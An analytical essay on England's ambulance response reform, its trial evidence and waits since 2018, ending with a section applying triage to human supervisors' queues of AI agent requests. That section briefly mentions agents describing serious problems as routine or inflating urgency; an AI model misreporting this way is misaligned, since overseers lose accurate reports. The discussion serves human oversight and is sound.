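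The share of calls closed by hear and treat did not change, although raising it was one of the main reasons for the longer assessment. Turner and colleagues suggest that control rooms had too few clinicians to give advice by phone, or that callers were sicker that winter. Either could be true. The full assessment also seldom gives a call the lowest priority, which may be a third explanation.

The evaluation's summary is slightly more positive than its results. It reports that the first vehicle reached Red 1 and Red 2 patients sooner, but this was true only of the longest waits. It also reports a benefit on all 12 measures of vehicle use, though the results show no change in two of them, both of which concern the number of vehicles arriving at Red 2 calls.

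### Did the later clock produce the 6.6 points?

In the pilot services, the eight-minute clock could start later, up to 180 seconds into the call, to allow time for the assessment. If an ambulance reached a Red 2 patient nine and a half minutes after the call connected, the recorded response time would be 8:30 with a clock start at 60 seconds, which misses the target, but 7:30 with a start at two minutes, which meets it, though the patient waited just as long.

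Turner and colleagues concluded that the later clock start gave the pilot services no advantage and that the gain was real "in terms of the measured standard". Control services could still send a vehicle or warn a crew before the clock began, whereas pilot services held theirs back, so their later clock came with a later departure.

During the pilots, services sent vehicles to Red 2 calls a minute later than before, yet the vehicles arrived just as soon after the call. The time between sending and arriving must therefore have fallen by roughly a minute, probably because a nearby vehicle was free more often. This was a real improvement in how the services ran, but it only made up for the minute spent on questions, so the typical patient waited as long as before. The score rose because it left that minute out.

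The size of the gain fits this reading. In Yorkshire's later figures for Category 1, crews reached 70% of patients within 8:15 and 80% within 9:36, or about 7% of patients in each minute around the eight-minute mark. If Red 2 response times were spread in a similar way, starting the clock a minute later would raise the share recorded as reached within eight minutes by about seven percentage points, without crews reaching any patient sooner.

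Another change lowered the score. A call automatically became a Red 2 if a crew arrived before the handler had finished. This happened less often once dispatchers waited, so the pilots lost some calls that would easily have met the target. NHS South, Central and West calls this a "technical loss of performance". Nobody has separated the two effects, so the 6.6 points do not measure what patients gained.

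### The 10,243 vehicles

The evaluators' best-known figure comes from one multiplication:

vehicles freed per week = reduction in vehicles sent per call × calls per week

They used the reductions in the services' own vehicles and the average weekly number of incidents in England. The last two columns of the table use the same method for vehicles that arrived.

| Category | Incidents per week | Fewer sent per call | Vehicles freed | Fewer arriving per call | Fewer arrivals |
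|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 3,570 | 0.10 | 357 | 0.06 | 214 |
| Red 2 | 64,995 | 0.06 | 3,900 | None | 0 |
| Green 2 | 49,883 | 0.12 | 5,986 | 0.02 | 998 |
| Total | 118,448 | | 10,243 | | 1,212 |

The analysis that includes London and the South West gives about 8,100 instead. If its estimates for Red 2 and Green 2 are both at the same end of their confidence intervals, the total could be as low as about 3,200 or as high as about 12,600. The direction is therefore fairly secure, but the total is too uncertain to justify a third significant figure.

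Turner and colleagues warned that 10,243 does not mean that many extra responses, because this depends on how services use each vehicle and for how long. The figure counts available vehicles, not hours worked by crewed vehicles. The warning matters because nearly nine in ten of the vehicles saved (last column) would have turned back before reaching the patient, and so would have been out of use only briefly.

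If each avoided stand-down saves five minutes and each avoided arrival saves half an hour, the total is about 1,360 vehicle hours a week, enough for some 930 jobs of the 88 minutes that an average Red call took. That is a useful gain for a change that needed no new ambulances, but over a year it comes to only about an eighth of the 606,000 hours the services lost in hospital queues in 2016.

### What happened under the new categories

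In each of the three Phase 2 services, the median time from call to first vehicle, across all patients, rose by two to three minutes, as expected after the share of calls with an eight-minute target fell from half to around a tenth. Patients who went to hospital did not typically arrive later, and in the South West and the West Midlands they arrived slightly sooner. This is a good sign that services were sending the right vehicle first.

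The results for the longest waits are hard to interpret. The 95th centile rose by almost 15 minutes in Yorkshire and fell by 324 seconds in the South West. The evaluation gives the South West figure as 22 minutes, but 324 seconds is about five minutes. The evaluators distrusted both changes because they could not see them in the plotted data.

The West Midlands is the clearest example. Cars made up a third of its vehicle hours before the trials and a tenth by February 2017. Between February 2015 and February 2017 it handled 11% more incidents with 4% fewer vehicle hours, and the average number of vehicles per incident fell from 1.26 to 1.10. But its eight-minute performance for the most urgent calls got worse over the trial. The service blamed hospital delays, the change of fleet, and the inclusion of more patients in the top category, which had "somewhat diluted" the highest priority. This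 is the service's own account, and it was the strongest performer of the ten before the trials, so other services could not count on the same savings.

For the second version of the categories, Turner and colleagues tested 39 measures for a trend in each of the three trial services. Of the 117 results, 93 showed no trend, which the evaluators took as a sign of stability during a hard winter. But a few months of fluctuating weekly figures can easily hide a real change. The evaluators also point out that response times kept getting worse in services using the old categories. That comparison favours the new categories, but the trial services may have differed from the rest in other ways. The evaluators concluded that they could not say the new model was better or worse than the old one, "only that it is different".

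They also estimated that Phase 2 freed a further 4,501 vehicles a week, based on an average reduction of 0.038 vehicles per incident. This estimate is much weaker than the first. The 0.038 is exactly the average of three reductions in their results: 0.021 in the West Midlands, 0.0895 in Yorkshire and 0.0035 in the South West. Yorkshire accounts for nearly four fifths of the sum of the three. The South West figure is the fall in a single week, and the average seems to leave out a rise of 0.023 in that service a few months earlier.

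### From the evaluation to the letter

The two estimates add up to 14,744, presumably the source of the 15,000 responses a week in Keogh's letter to the health secretary. That is about 767,000 a year, which would also explain why NHS England expected "up to 750,000 patients" to receive an immediate response "rather than joining a queue". That claim equates each vehicle freed with one patient reached, an interpretation the evaluators had warned against.

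The letter also claimed that differences in response time between rural and urban patients would be "significantly reduced". Turner and colleagues found no clear trend across the three services. At the start, the median wait for a first vehicle was longer in rural areas than in cities by 313 seconds in the South West, 41 in the West Midlands and 50 in Yorkshire. Under the new categories the gaps were 350, 65 and 29, so two of the three had grown. The gap between the longest waits shrank in the South West, but on that measure city patients had been waiting longer than rural ones.

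Keogh called the evidence "comprehensive and compelling". The evaluators supported the reform. They saw no reason to stop dispatch on disposition, and they called the new categories a realistic alternative to a target that services were plainly not meeting. But they also wrote that it was too early to say whether the new model was the right one. Keogh's letter to the health secretary similarly turned a cautious estimate of lives saved into a promise, and it did not make clear how much of the evidence came from Phase 1.

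### No incidents in 14 million calls

The claim most likely to reassure a minister was that the trials had covered 14 million calls with "no patient safety or adverse incidents attributed to the ARP". The evaluation's wording is similar but refers to incidents that services had identified or reported, so how strong the claim is depends on how services looked for them.

Each service checked its incident-reporting software daily for cases that might involve the new method, reviewed its investigations of serious incidents, and audited samples of 999 calls. Staff also reviewed cardiac arrests that had been put in a low category based on the early questions and, in Phase 2, calls with long waits. The services reported to the programme every week. One service investigated a delayed response and concluded that the call handler's action, not dispatch on disposition, had caused it.

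Monitoring of this kind is good at catching gross failures, such as software that drops calls or a triage question that sends choking patients to the back of the queue. With thousands of calls every day, such a failure would have shown up quickly, so the fact that none did is some evidence of safety.

Incident reporting is poor at detecting a small increase in an existing risk. Somebody has to notice the harm, report it, and decide that the new method caused it, and the people deciding worked for the service running the trial. Patients were already waiting too long before 2015, so when a woman died after a two-hour wait in January 2016, an investigator could reasonably blame a busy night. If the changes had caused one extra death in every 100,000 calls, there would have been 140 extra deaths in 14 million calls, or fewer than one a month in each of the ten services. Each would have looked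 like the deaths that happened anyway.

Services could not trace every harm to its cause, so finding none attributed to the change in 14 million calls is much less reassuring than it seems. If they had traced every one, the result would put the risk below about one in 4.7 million. The evaluation does not compare the total number of serious incidents in pilot and control services before and after the change, which would have been a better check because it requires no judgement about what caused each incident.

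### What the staff said

Staff in the trial services answered three online surveys. The first, in the winter of 2015–16, drew 584 replies, four fifths of them from ambulance crews. Three quarters of the control room staff who answered thought they could now choose a more suitable vehicle, and 64.5% of crews thought they were being stood down less often, which agrees with the weekly figures. But 42% of the control room staff thought hear and treat had increased, when the measured rate had not changed.

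Crews liked the new categories less. In the second survey, which had 687 replies, 35% of crews thought that identification of the most urgent calls had got worse, up from 12% in the first. The share of all staff who thought their service was managing demand worse rose from 10% to 28%. Only 124 people answered the third survey, too few for percentages, but crews described driving long distances past vehicles that were closer to the patient, finishing shifts late, and starting many visits by apologising for the wait. Some complained that elderly people with fractures after a fall were in Category 4 while cut fingers were in Category 3.

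Several thousand frontline staff did not reply, and those who did may have been the most annoyed or the most enthusiastic. Unlike call handlers, crews also see the patient, so every triage mistake looks obvious to them. Even so, their worry about very ill people left waiting in Category 2 was a safety concern, and it did not appear in the incident reports.

### Outcomes nobody measured

The trials did not establish whether patients did better or worse, which Turner and colleagues call a major limitation. Services routinely reported on only three conditions, cardiac arrest, heart attack and stroke, and these reports included patient outcomes only for cardiac arrest. The monthly numbers were small and arrived at least three months late.

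A longer trial might have been able to test for an effect on survival after cardiac arrest. England has nearly 29,000 cases a year, so four of its ten ambulance services would see about 5,700 in six months. Comparing these patients with the same number in control services could reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 percentage points or more. The programme's hoped-for gain from recognising arrests 30 seconds sooner was less than one point. A full year would have lowered the detectable difference to about one point. But after an interim analysis in May 2016, NHS England extended dispatch on disposition to every service that October, which left no control services.

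The trials did not record whether other patients died, were left with a lasting disability or suffered pain. NHS South, Central and West explains that following patients through hospital would have needed data-sharing agreements and was outside the programme's scope. The information existed, because the economists who studied crew sickness later linked such hospital records for years that include the trials. NHS South, Central and West assumed that the longer assessment carried no extra risk for Red 1 patients, because their response times had not changed, and that their experience was unaffected, because no service had reported a serious incident. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second relies too heavily on incident reports, since a patient can have a miserable wait without anybody filing one.

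The impact assessment also could not give an objective value for the savings, because the services had started from such different positions. The savings were expected to come from avoiding future costs, not from releasing cash. They had to be weighed against the cost of new ambulances, and possibly of more staff, which each service would have to work out for itself. Two-person ambulances cost more to run than cars, so a service that replaces cars with ambulances can put fewer vehicles on the road for the same money.

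### What the 2018 review added

By November 2017 every English service had adopted the new categories. NHS England published a review the following year, and the same Sheffield team did the analysis. Its figures cover the first months, during a hard winter, when most services missed most of the new standards. Two of the ten services met the seven-minute mean standard for Category 1, three met both Category 2 standards, and one met the Category 3 standard. In one service, 5% of Category 3 patients waited more than six hours and 25 minutes.

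The evaluators also repeated their before-and-after analysis in five services, adding the East Midlands and the North West. The median time from call to first vehicle had risen in all five, by between 70 seconds in the West Midlands and six minutes in the South West, and in two it was still rising by eight seconds a week. The review calls the effect on most callers "minimal", which is fair for the West Midlands but less so for the South West. The reform deliberately allowed most patients to wait longer, so an increase does not by itself count against it. Median time to hospital did not change in three of the five, which again suggests that patients were getting a suitable vehicle first.

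The review found one side effect that the trials had not. People who had been waiting a long time seemed to be ringing 999 again to ask where the ambulance was, and their calls may have delayed the answering of new ones. Services wrote scripts telling callers what to expect, and the review recommended a standard version.

It again found no serious incidents attributable to the programme. But it also announced that services would set up a formal, standard process for reporting and reviewing such incidents, which implies that they had no common process during the trials. Services would also count the patients in each category who waited more than two or three times the 90th-centile standard.

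## What happens to the ranking when there are too few ambulances?

If crews can attend 20 patients an hour and 22 need an ambulance, the queue grows by two an hour whatever categories the callers are in, and the ranking only decides which patients wait. Most services missed most of the new standards in the first winter after the reform, and performance later got much worse, so this has been the categories' main effect.

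### How a queue passes a shortage down

Suppose a county has 30 crews and the average job takes 90 minutes, about as long as an average Red call took in 2015–16. When all the crews are busy, they complete 20 jobs an hour, so one comes free every three minutes on average. That crew always goes to the person who has waited longest in the highest category with anyone waiting.

The calls in the example follow the national pattern for January 2026. The *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) from NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reports 837,464 incidents that month, of which 82,634 (10%) were Category 1 and 429,214 (51%) were Category 2. For simplicity, the example assumes that all other calls also need a crew, although real services close about half of them by telephone.

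For patients who ring when every crew is busy, queueing theory has a standard formula for the average time before a crew sets off:

wait = gap between crews coming free ÷ [(1 − A) × (1 − B)]

A is the share of the crews' time spent on categories above the patient's own, and B also includes the patient's own category. With 18 calls an hour, Category 1 takes up 9% of the crews' time, and Categories 1 and 2 together take up 55%. A Category 2 patient therefore waits 3 ÷ (0.91 × 0.45), or about seven minutes, plus the drive. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that the average job takes equally long in every category.

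| Calls an hour | Category 1 wait | Category 2 wait | Everyone else's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.3 min | 6 min | 29 min |
| 18 | 3.3 min | 7 min | 67 min |
| 19 | 3.3 min | 8 min | 2 h 23 min |
| 22 | 3.4 min | 10 min | Grows until the rush ends |
| 28 | 3.5 min | 24 min | Grows until the rush ends |

As calls rise from 16 to 19 an hour, the wait for Category 2 grows by a minute and a half, while the wait for the lower categories rises fivefold. Crews can do 20 jobs an hour, so at 22 calls the lower categories no longer have a stable average wait. At 28 calls, the top two categories take 17 of those 20 jobs. That leaves three for nearly 11 other callers, so the queue grows by about eight people every hour.

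Category 1 waits hardly change because the category is small. Category 2 gets some protection, but its wait has quadrupled at 28 calls an hour because its patients are mostly queueing behind each other. If it contained a quarter of all calls instead of half, its wait at the same call rate would be seven minutes, because fewer patients would share its priority.

In a real control room Category 2 is larger still, because calls that clinicians close by telephone never join the queue for a vehicle. Hearnshaw (2026), in *Quarterly National Ambulance Data Report*, counted 13,343 Category 2 incidents a day in June 2026, when crews attended about 21,700 incidents a day of every kind. That is 61%. (The totals for the four categories add up to slightly less than the number of attended incidents, so they evidently leave out calls that ended on the telephone.)

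### The record since 2018

Waits in England have roughly followed this pattern. The figures for December 2022, the worst month on record, come from *Ambulance response times* (2025) by the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity. Those for January 2026 come from the health minister Karin Smyth's written answer to Parliament in *Ambulance Services* (2026), and those for July 2026 from NHS England.

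| Measure | Standard | December 2022 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1, mean | 7 min | Over 10 min | 8 min 8 s | 8 min |
| Category 2, mean | 18 min | 1 h 33 min | 35 min | 30 min |
| Category 2, 90th centile | 40 min | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 14 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Category 3, 90th centile | 2 h | Over 11 h | 5 h 2 min | 4 h 20 min |

In December 2022 the Category 1 mean response time was about one and a half times its standard, while the other three measures were all more than five times theirs. Category 2 therefore did about as badly against its standards as Category 3, despite its higher priority. One would expect this if Category 2 calls alone nearly filled the crews' time.

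During the first Covid lockdown, Category 2 incidents fell to 323,047 in May 2020, 16% fewer than a year earlier, and services met both the 18-minute and 40-minute standards for the first time since they took effect. The mean Category 3 wait fell to 29 minutes, compared with 4 hours 19 minutes in December 2022, about nine times as long. Fewer calls were not the only cause. Nuffield Trust notes that the roads were quieter and that trusts may have brought in staff from other services.

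Category 1 responses have slowed somewhat too. Crews averaged 6 minutes 54 seconds in May 2019 and last met the seven-minute standard in April 2021, when they averaged exactly seven minutes. The formula counts only the wait for a crew to come free and treats every crew as equally near. In practice, the nearest free crew is farther away when most of the others are busy, which probably accounts for much of the extra one to three minutes. But according to NHS England, crews are again meeting the standard for the longest waits, and have reached at least 90% of these calls within 15 minutes in every month since December 2024.

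NHS England published a recovery plan in January 2023, after the worst winter on record. The 18-minute standard for Category 2 calls was no longer achievable, and the plan set a temporary goal of a 30-minute average for 2023/24, which was kept for the next two years. The plan also promised more than 800 new ambulances, but by February 2024 only 300 were reported to be on the road. The average Category 2 response time in 2024/25 was 35 minutes 11 seconds.

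Performance then improved, though not steadily. The average response time was 24 minutes 27 seconds in April 2026, the fastest month in five years, according to NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026). NHS England's figures show that it was back up to 32 minutes 31 seconds in June, during a heatwave, and 29 minutes 49 seconds in July. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, published in October 2025, had set a goal of 25 minutes for 2026/27. Services met it in April but missed it in July, when the average would have met the old goal of 30 minutes. Demand has since risen again. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026), published in November, reports that October was the busiest month ever, with almost 870,000 incidents. That is 28,046 a day, 7.7% more than in October 2025.

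### Fifteen more minutes

The clinicians who designed Category 2 defined it as the patients for whom a further 15 minutes was likely to affect the outcome. In January 2026 these patients waited on average 17 minutes longer than the standard. The average wait exceeded the standard by 12 minutes in July and by an hour and a quarter in December 2022. If the definition is right, the shortage has been harming large numbers of patients, and there should be measurable harm among those with average waits as well as those with the longest.

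The national categories did not keep the fifteen minutes, however. The published definition covers potentially serious conditions that "may require rapid assessment" but does not state how long is too long, so it provides no way to tell when the category has failed.

Heart attack data allow a rough check on how much these delays matter. If each 30 minutes of delay raises the risk of death by up to 7%, as the national audit analysis found, the 17 extra minutes in January would raise it by up to 4%, taking a 10% risk to at most 10.4%. The 75 extra minutes in December 2022 could take it to about 11.8%. Across thousands of patients, this would mean additional deaths, but the effect is much smaller than the definition suggests. Most people who call with chest pain are not having a heart attack. The same wait might do more or less harm to a patient with sepsis or a bad asthma attack, but nobody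 has measured those effects well enough to say.

The interim goal also doesn't measure the spread of waits. A service with a 30-minute average could be reaching nearly everybody in half an hour, or most people in 15 minutes and the rest in two hours. In July, when the national average was just under 30 minutes, about one Category 2 patient in ten waited over an hour. That proportion is approximate because NHS England averages the trusts' 90th centiles instead of calculating one from all patients nationally. The studies that found no benefit from speed included hardly any waits that long.

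### Ambulances outside hospitals

Very little of this delay comes from answering the telephone. In June 2022, with about 30,000 calls a day, callers waited an average of 36 seconds for an answer. Four years later, with the same number of calls, the average was seven seconds. Once the call has been answered, the patient still has to wait for an ambulance to become free.

One reason for the shortage is that crews cannot leave a hospital until its staff take over the patient. Handover should take no more than 15 minutes, but it averaged 37 minutes 39 seconds in January 2026 and 28 minutes 7 seconds in July, according to NHS England. Hearnshaw, who analyses data for AACE, the association of ambulance chief executives, estimates that handovers running past 15 minutes lost services as much time each day in June as keeping 150 crewed ambulances parked outside hospitals day and night. At 88 minutes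 a job, that time would have been enough for about 2,450 jobs a day, or 11% of the incidents crews attended.

An 11% loss can lengthen waits by much more than 11%. In July, crews took 58% of the patients they attended to an emergency department. At that rate, January's average overrun of 23 minutes at the hospital door added about 13 minutes to the average job. Suppose that in the county with 30 crews the average job lengthens by only ten minutes, from 90 to 100. The crews can then complete 18 jobs an hour instead of 20. In a rush of 28 calls an hour, Categories 1 and 2 together take up 95% of their time, and the formula gives a Category 2 wait of 77 minutes instead of 24. A queue would need many hours to grow that long, and on an ordinary evening the rush would end first, but in a bad winter the rush can last for weeks.

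The crews are queueing because the hospital is full. A patient who is well enough to go home but has nowhere suitable to go, or nobody to arrange care there, stays in a ward bed. The patient in the emergency department who needs that bed stays on a trolley, and the one in the ambulance waits for the trolley space. NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 patients occupied 94.9% of adult acute beds, and that on an average day 13,647 of them were medically fit to leave. The number of patients a day who had waited 12 hours or more for a bed after doctors decided to admit them rose from 43 in June 2021 to 1,649 in June 2026. Ambulance response times depend on these numbers, but an ambulance trust can do almost nothing about them.

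The summer of 2026 showed that a small increase in demand can cause long delays. The King's Fund, a health think tank, estimated that the June and July heatwaves caused about 14,600 additional ambulance incidents, according to LBC's *Thousands of patients left waiting in ambulances during summer heatwaves*. These made up less than 1% of all incidents in those two months, but they fell on a small number of days. About 5% of handovers each day took more than an hour before the first heatwave, compared with 14% on 29 June. On 26 June, the hottest day of the month, the average Category 2 response took over an hour, twice the monthly figure.

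Heat also affects how many crews are available. Ambulance support staff had the highest sickness rate of any NHS staff group in all three summer months, reaching 8.41% in August. The study of crew sickness gives some reason to think that patients die as a result. The heatwave figures therefore reflect more callers, fewer staff to send and slower hospitals, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

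Handovers have still improved. The 14% that counted as a crisis on 29 June was the average for the whole of October 2024, when the mean handover took 40 minutes 21 seconds, according to NHS Providers' *Demand and activity*. AACE's *National Ambulance Data Full Data to December 2025* (2026) shows that every delay of more than three hours occurred at a handful of trusts.

But faster handovers do not shorten response times by the same amount. In January 2026 the average handover was nearly three minutes quicker than a year before, yet the Category 2 mean response time improved by only 35 seconds. It was the busiest January on record, and rising demand took up most of the time saved at hospitals.

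### Ringing callers back

Services that cannot get more ambulances can reassess the patients waiting for one. The 2023 recovery plan included better clinical assessment of calls, and one way of doing this is to divide Category 2. A nurse or paramedic in the control room rings back callers whose codes suggest less danger, asks the open questions that a scripted system does not, and decides whether each patient should keep their place, wait longer or manage without an ambulance.

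In the example with 30 crews, the average Category 2 patient waits 24 minutes during the rush of 28 calls an hour. If clinicians split the category into two equal halves and crews always go to the upper half first, the upper half waits an average of seven minutes and the lower half 41. The overall average is still 24 minutes because the number of crews is the same.

| What the control room does | Upper half of Category 2 | Lower half | Average |
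|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 24 min | 24 min | 24 min |
| Splits the category in two | 7 min | 41 min | 24 min |
| Closes one call in ten by telephone, no split | 16 min | 16 min | 16 min |

The split is worthwhile only if the clinician can tell which patients lose most by waiting. A random split would help half of the urgent patients and harm the other half by the same amount. Any split better than random helps urgent patients on average, but each one put in the wrong half waits 17 minutes longer than if nobody had rung back. The safety of the practice therefore depends on how many such cases the clinician misses. Average response times will not show this, and neither will incident reports, for the same reasons that those reports were weak evidence in the trials. A proper test would link the moved callers to their hospital and death records and compare them with similar callers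 whom nobody rang back.

There is reason to expect a clinician to do better than the script, because NHS Pathways seldom gave low-acuity calls its lowest priority, so the upper categories must include many patients who need not be there. But in the trials, an attempt to separate Category 2 patients who needed transport from those who did not, also made by telephone, failed almost completely. A clinician who spends ten minutes on each call can ring only six people an hour, and might otherwise be out on an ambulance.

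Closing calls has a much larger effect on the queue than sorting them. In the example, if clinicians close one Category 2 call in ten, the average wait for the rest falls by a third, from 24 minutes to 16, because the crews were almost fully occupied.

Hear and treat, in which a call is closed by telephone, has roughly doubled since the reform. It accounted for about 10% of calls in 2015–16. NHS England reports that it reached 20.2% of incidents in June 2026, the highest share on record, and was 19.8% in July. The reform's longer assessment was meant to increase hear and treat but did not do so during the trials, so the growth is probably due more to the clinicians whom services have since put in their control rooms than to the extra minutes of scripted questions.

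If the share of incidents handled by telephone had stayed at 10%, crews would have had about 2,600 more incidents a day to attend in July, slightly more than the 2,450 jobs a day they lost to slow handovers in June. This comparison overstates the time saved, since many of those visits would have been short, with no journey to hospital. Still, the two effects are of similar size, and for several years the time saved may have done little more than offset the time lost. In the year to June 2026, ambulance services handled 9.6 million incidents, 19% more than three years earlier. Category 1 incidents grew by 4% and Category 2 by 13%, and much of the remaining growth was apparently handled by telephone.

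It is less clear how many of these callers did not need a visit. During the June heatwave, the share of calls closed by telephone peaked on the hottest days. Hearnshaw suggests that services sent their vehicles to the most acutely ill and passed less serious heat-related problems to clinicians on the telephone. That may well be the whole explanation, but the share would also have risen if clinicians under pressure had closed calls on 26 June that they would have sent a crew to on an ordinary day, and heat is dangerous for the frail people who are likely to play down how ill they feel. Counting how many of the callers dealt with by telephone rang 999 again or died would help to tell the two explanations apart.

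Telephone advice also affects average response times, because callers who get no ambulance are not counted. If clinicians close the calls of the least ill, who would otherwise have waited longest, the average for the category falls even if crews reach the other patients no sooner.

### Whether to keep eighteen minutes

The government aims to return to the original standard by the end of 2028/29, eleven years after ministers accepted it. The framework that set the 25-minute goal runs until then. Smyth told Parliament in March 2026 that by the end of that period crews should reach Category 2 patients in 18 minutes on average, and nine in ten of them within 40 minutes.

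In its response to the 2025/26 planning guidance, the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE) supported keeping the 30-minute goal for the time being, while warning that money was tight. It hoped to return eventually to what it called the "clinically-determined target of 18 minutes". That description overstates the target's clinical basis, because NHS England based it largely on what the trial services had achieved.

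There is still a good case for keeping the 18-minute target. A government that loosens the standard whenever it can't meet the old one will eventually accept any wait, and a 30-minute target would have let it count July 2026 as a success. Trusts can also cite the 18-minute target when they ask for more crews. The evidence for 18 minutes is weak, but that doesn't justify a longer wait, because nobody has shown that 30 minutes is safe.

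The case for splitting Category 2 is stronger than the case for changing its target time. Crews have to meet the same average for a man having a heart attack and a teenager whose fit has stopped, and a service gets the same credit for saving ten minutes on either. Wales has already split its most urgent group and judges part of it by whether patients' hearts restart. England could set a strict target for the Category 2 calls where delay is known to do harm, including heart attack and stroke, and a longer one for the rest. But the same telephone questions would have to tell the two groups apart, and a strict limit on the smaller group would give staff a reason to be selective about whom they put in it, as they were with category A.

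Splitting Category 2 or changing its target would not free any crews. Services have to cut the average Category 2 wait by 12 minutes from July's level in under three years, while Category 2 incidents are growing by nearly 4% a year. Ending handover delays would free about a tenth of crews' capacity, equal to roughly three years of that growth.

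## Which requests from AI agents gain from a fast human answer?

A person who supervises several AI agents also has a queue, in which some requests gain a great deal from a fast answer and others gain nothing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. A person gives the agent a goal, and it works through the steps until it finishes or needs something from them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clear up a vague instruction (13%), to get a password or other access (12%) and to get approval for an action (11%). A request or an automatic alert is an escalation if a person has to make a decision in response.

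The supervisor's time is limited. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer at the company who faced "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same internal study that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Sending people more requests also makes their answers worse, because people who approve one prompt after another stop looking closely at them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If agents send requests faster than people can settle them, the backlog grows. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models a team's backlog of escalations by adding new requests and subtracting resolved ones, which is the same arithmetic as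 a queue for ambulances.

### Whether to ask, and how soon to answer

Much recent work on agents that ask for help concerns whether they should ask at all. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts the burden on the user of answering from the answer's expected value. In one method in *PACT* (2026), a robot working with people asks when the estimated need for help exceeds the harm of an interruption divided by the harm of a mistake. If a mistake is twenty times as bad as an interruption, the robot asks whenever it puts the need above 5%. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) calls in an expert after more than three failures in a row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to consider whether people can undo an action, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is, what the action costs and whether it is new.

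Cost, doubt and irreversibility are reasonable grounds for deciding whether a person should see a request, but they are little help in choosing which of seven waiting requests to open first, because an action that is expensive, doubtful and irreversible can often wait until tomorrow.

The clinicians who drew up the English ambulance categories asked how waiting another minute, quarter of an hour or hour would affect the patient. The same question sorts requests from AI agents into four kinds. This sorting is an argument by analogy. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind it, mostly in simulations, but nobody seems to have tried it on a real queue of requests.

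### Four kinds of request

Delay usually does the most damage when harm is already under way outside the agent's workspace, which is the set of files and accounts that people have set aside for its task, usually with some way to undo mistakes. Suppose an agent puts a bug fix on an online shop's live website, and the shop begins to charge customers twice. Wrong bills, refunds and complaints will keep increasing until someone with the authority to remove the fix does so. This example is invented, but Anthropic found agents deploying fixes to live web applications, and counted this among the riskier uses of agents.

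When a request has a real external deadline, delay does no harm until the deadline is close, and then it does a lot of harm at once. An agent preparing a company's tax return may need to know how to treat one payment, and the tax office accepts returns until midnight. If the agent needs only a few minutes to finish, an answer at ten in the evening is as good as one at noon, but an answer at one in the morning comes too late to avoid the penalty. The eight-minute target for ambulances, by contrast, set a cutoff at a point where patients' outcomes did not suddenly change. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that tax-related requests to Claude surge around filing deadlines, so questions like this one probably reach reviewers in bunches, when there is least time to answer them.

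When an AI agent has stopped safely to ask a question, a slow answer only delays its work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents working for the same person in Codex, OpenAI's coding system. One is preparing a report on each day's sales and has asked what time zone to use for the start and end of the day. The other is building an online checkout and has asked whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and nothing breaks while they wait. The wait is a small, steady loss of time for the owner if somebody needs the report today, and close to no loss if it is for next week.

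A report that needs no decision does not need a fast answer. If an agent checks a company's backups every night and writes that they all finished, somebody can read the whole week's messages together when convenient. People should still read some of these reports, because an agent can describe a serious problem as routine, much as call handlers logged 21 cardiac arrests as minor medical problems.

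### Requests that only look urgent

An engineer quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) compared supervising agents to looking after several children at once, each with worries that demand equal attention. The agents' requests may look alike on screen, but the losses at stake can differ a thousandfold.

Severity is how bad the result would be if the decision went wrong, and urgency is how much worse the result gets with each minute of waiting. The two are easily confused. If an agent asks permission to delete ten years of customer records and then stops, a careless approval could ruin the company, but the records are safe while the agent waits. The severity is a reason to give the request to a senior person who has time to consider it, but not a reason to answer quickly. The double charges are the opposite case, because staff can refund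 every one but more accumulate each minute.

Rushing a high-stakes decision can also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people under mental overload fall back on quick, habitual judgement and do not easily switch to careful reasoning mid-task. A reviewer with a five-minute target for the deletion request is probably more likely to approve it without checking which records it covers.

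Urgent wording is weak evidence of urgency because an agent can add it to any message. An agent may well put "URGENT" at the top of a backup report if the person who set it up described the task as critical. If reviewers open the most alarming messages first, everyone who sets up an agent has a reason to make its messages alarming.

Sometimes the agent has set the deadline itself. It may plan to publish a new page by 15:00, only because the plan had to include a time, and then request approval by 15:00. The reviewer can check by asking whether anyone outside the project would refuse the work at 15:01. Such a deadline is real only if the system treats silence as consent, for example by letting the agent go ahead after ten minutes without an answer. In that case, changing the setting so that silence counts as refusal is better than hurrying the reviewer.

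A user's impatience is harder to dismiss, because a person waiting on a stopped agent is losing time. That loss should count, at whatever his time is worth, but it does not grow faster when he gets annoyed or sends more messages asking what has happened. Repeated messages can also slow the queue for everybody, as repeat 999 calls may have done after the ambulance reform.

### What a pause can and cannot do

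Many requests can wait if the agent pauses safely. If it stops before it acts, keeps its work and leaves nothing half changed outside its workspace, the reviewer can take the request in its turn, because waiting doesn't change the situation. Most coding work can be paused this way. According to the AI Agent Index entry *Claude Code*, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands or edits files, and the user can pause or stop it at any time.

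But stopping the agent does not stop the effects of what it has already done. The fix that charges customers twice stays on the website, and the loss continues at the same rate. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring about permanent damage but less so about urgency, because a reversible action can keep doing harm until somebody reverses it.

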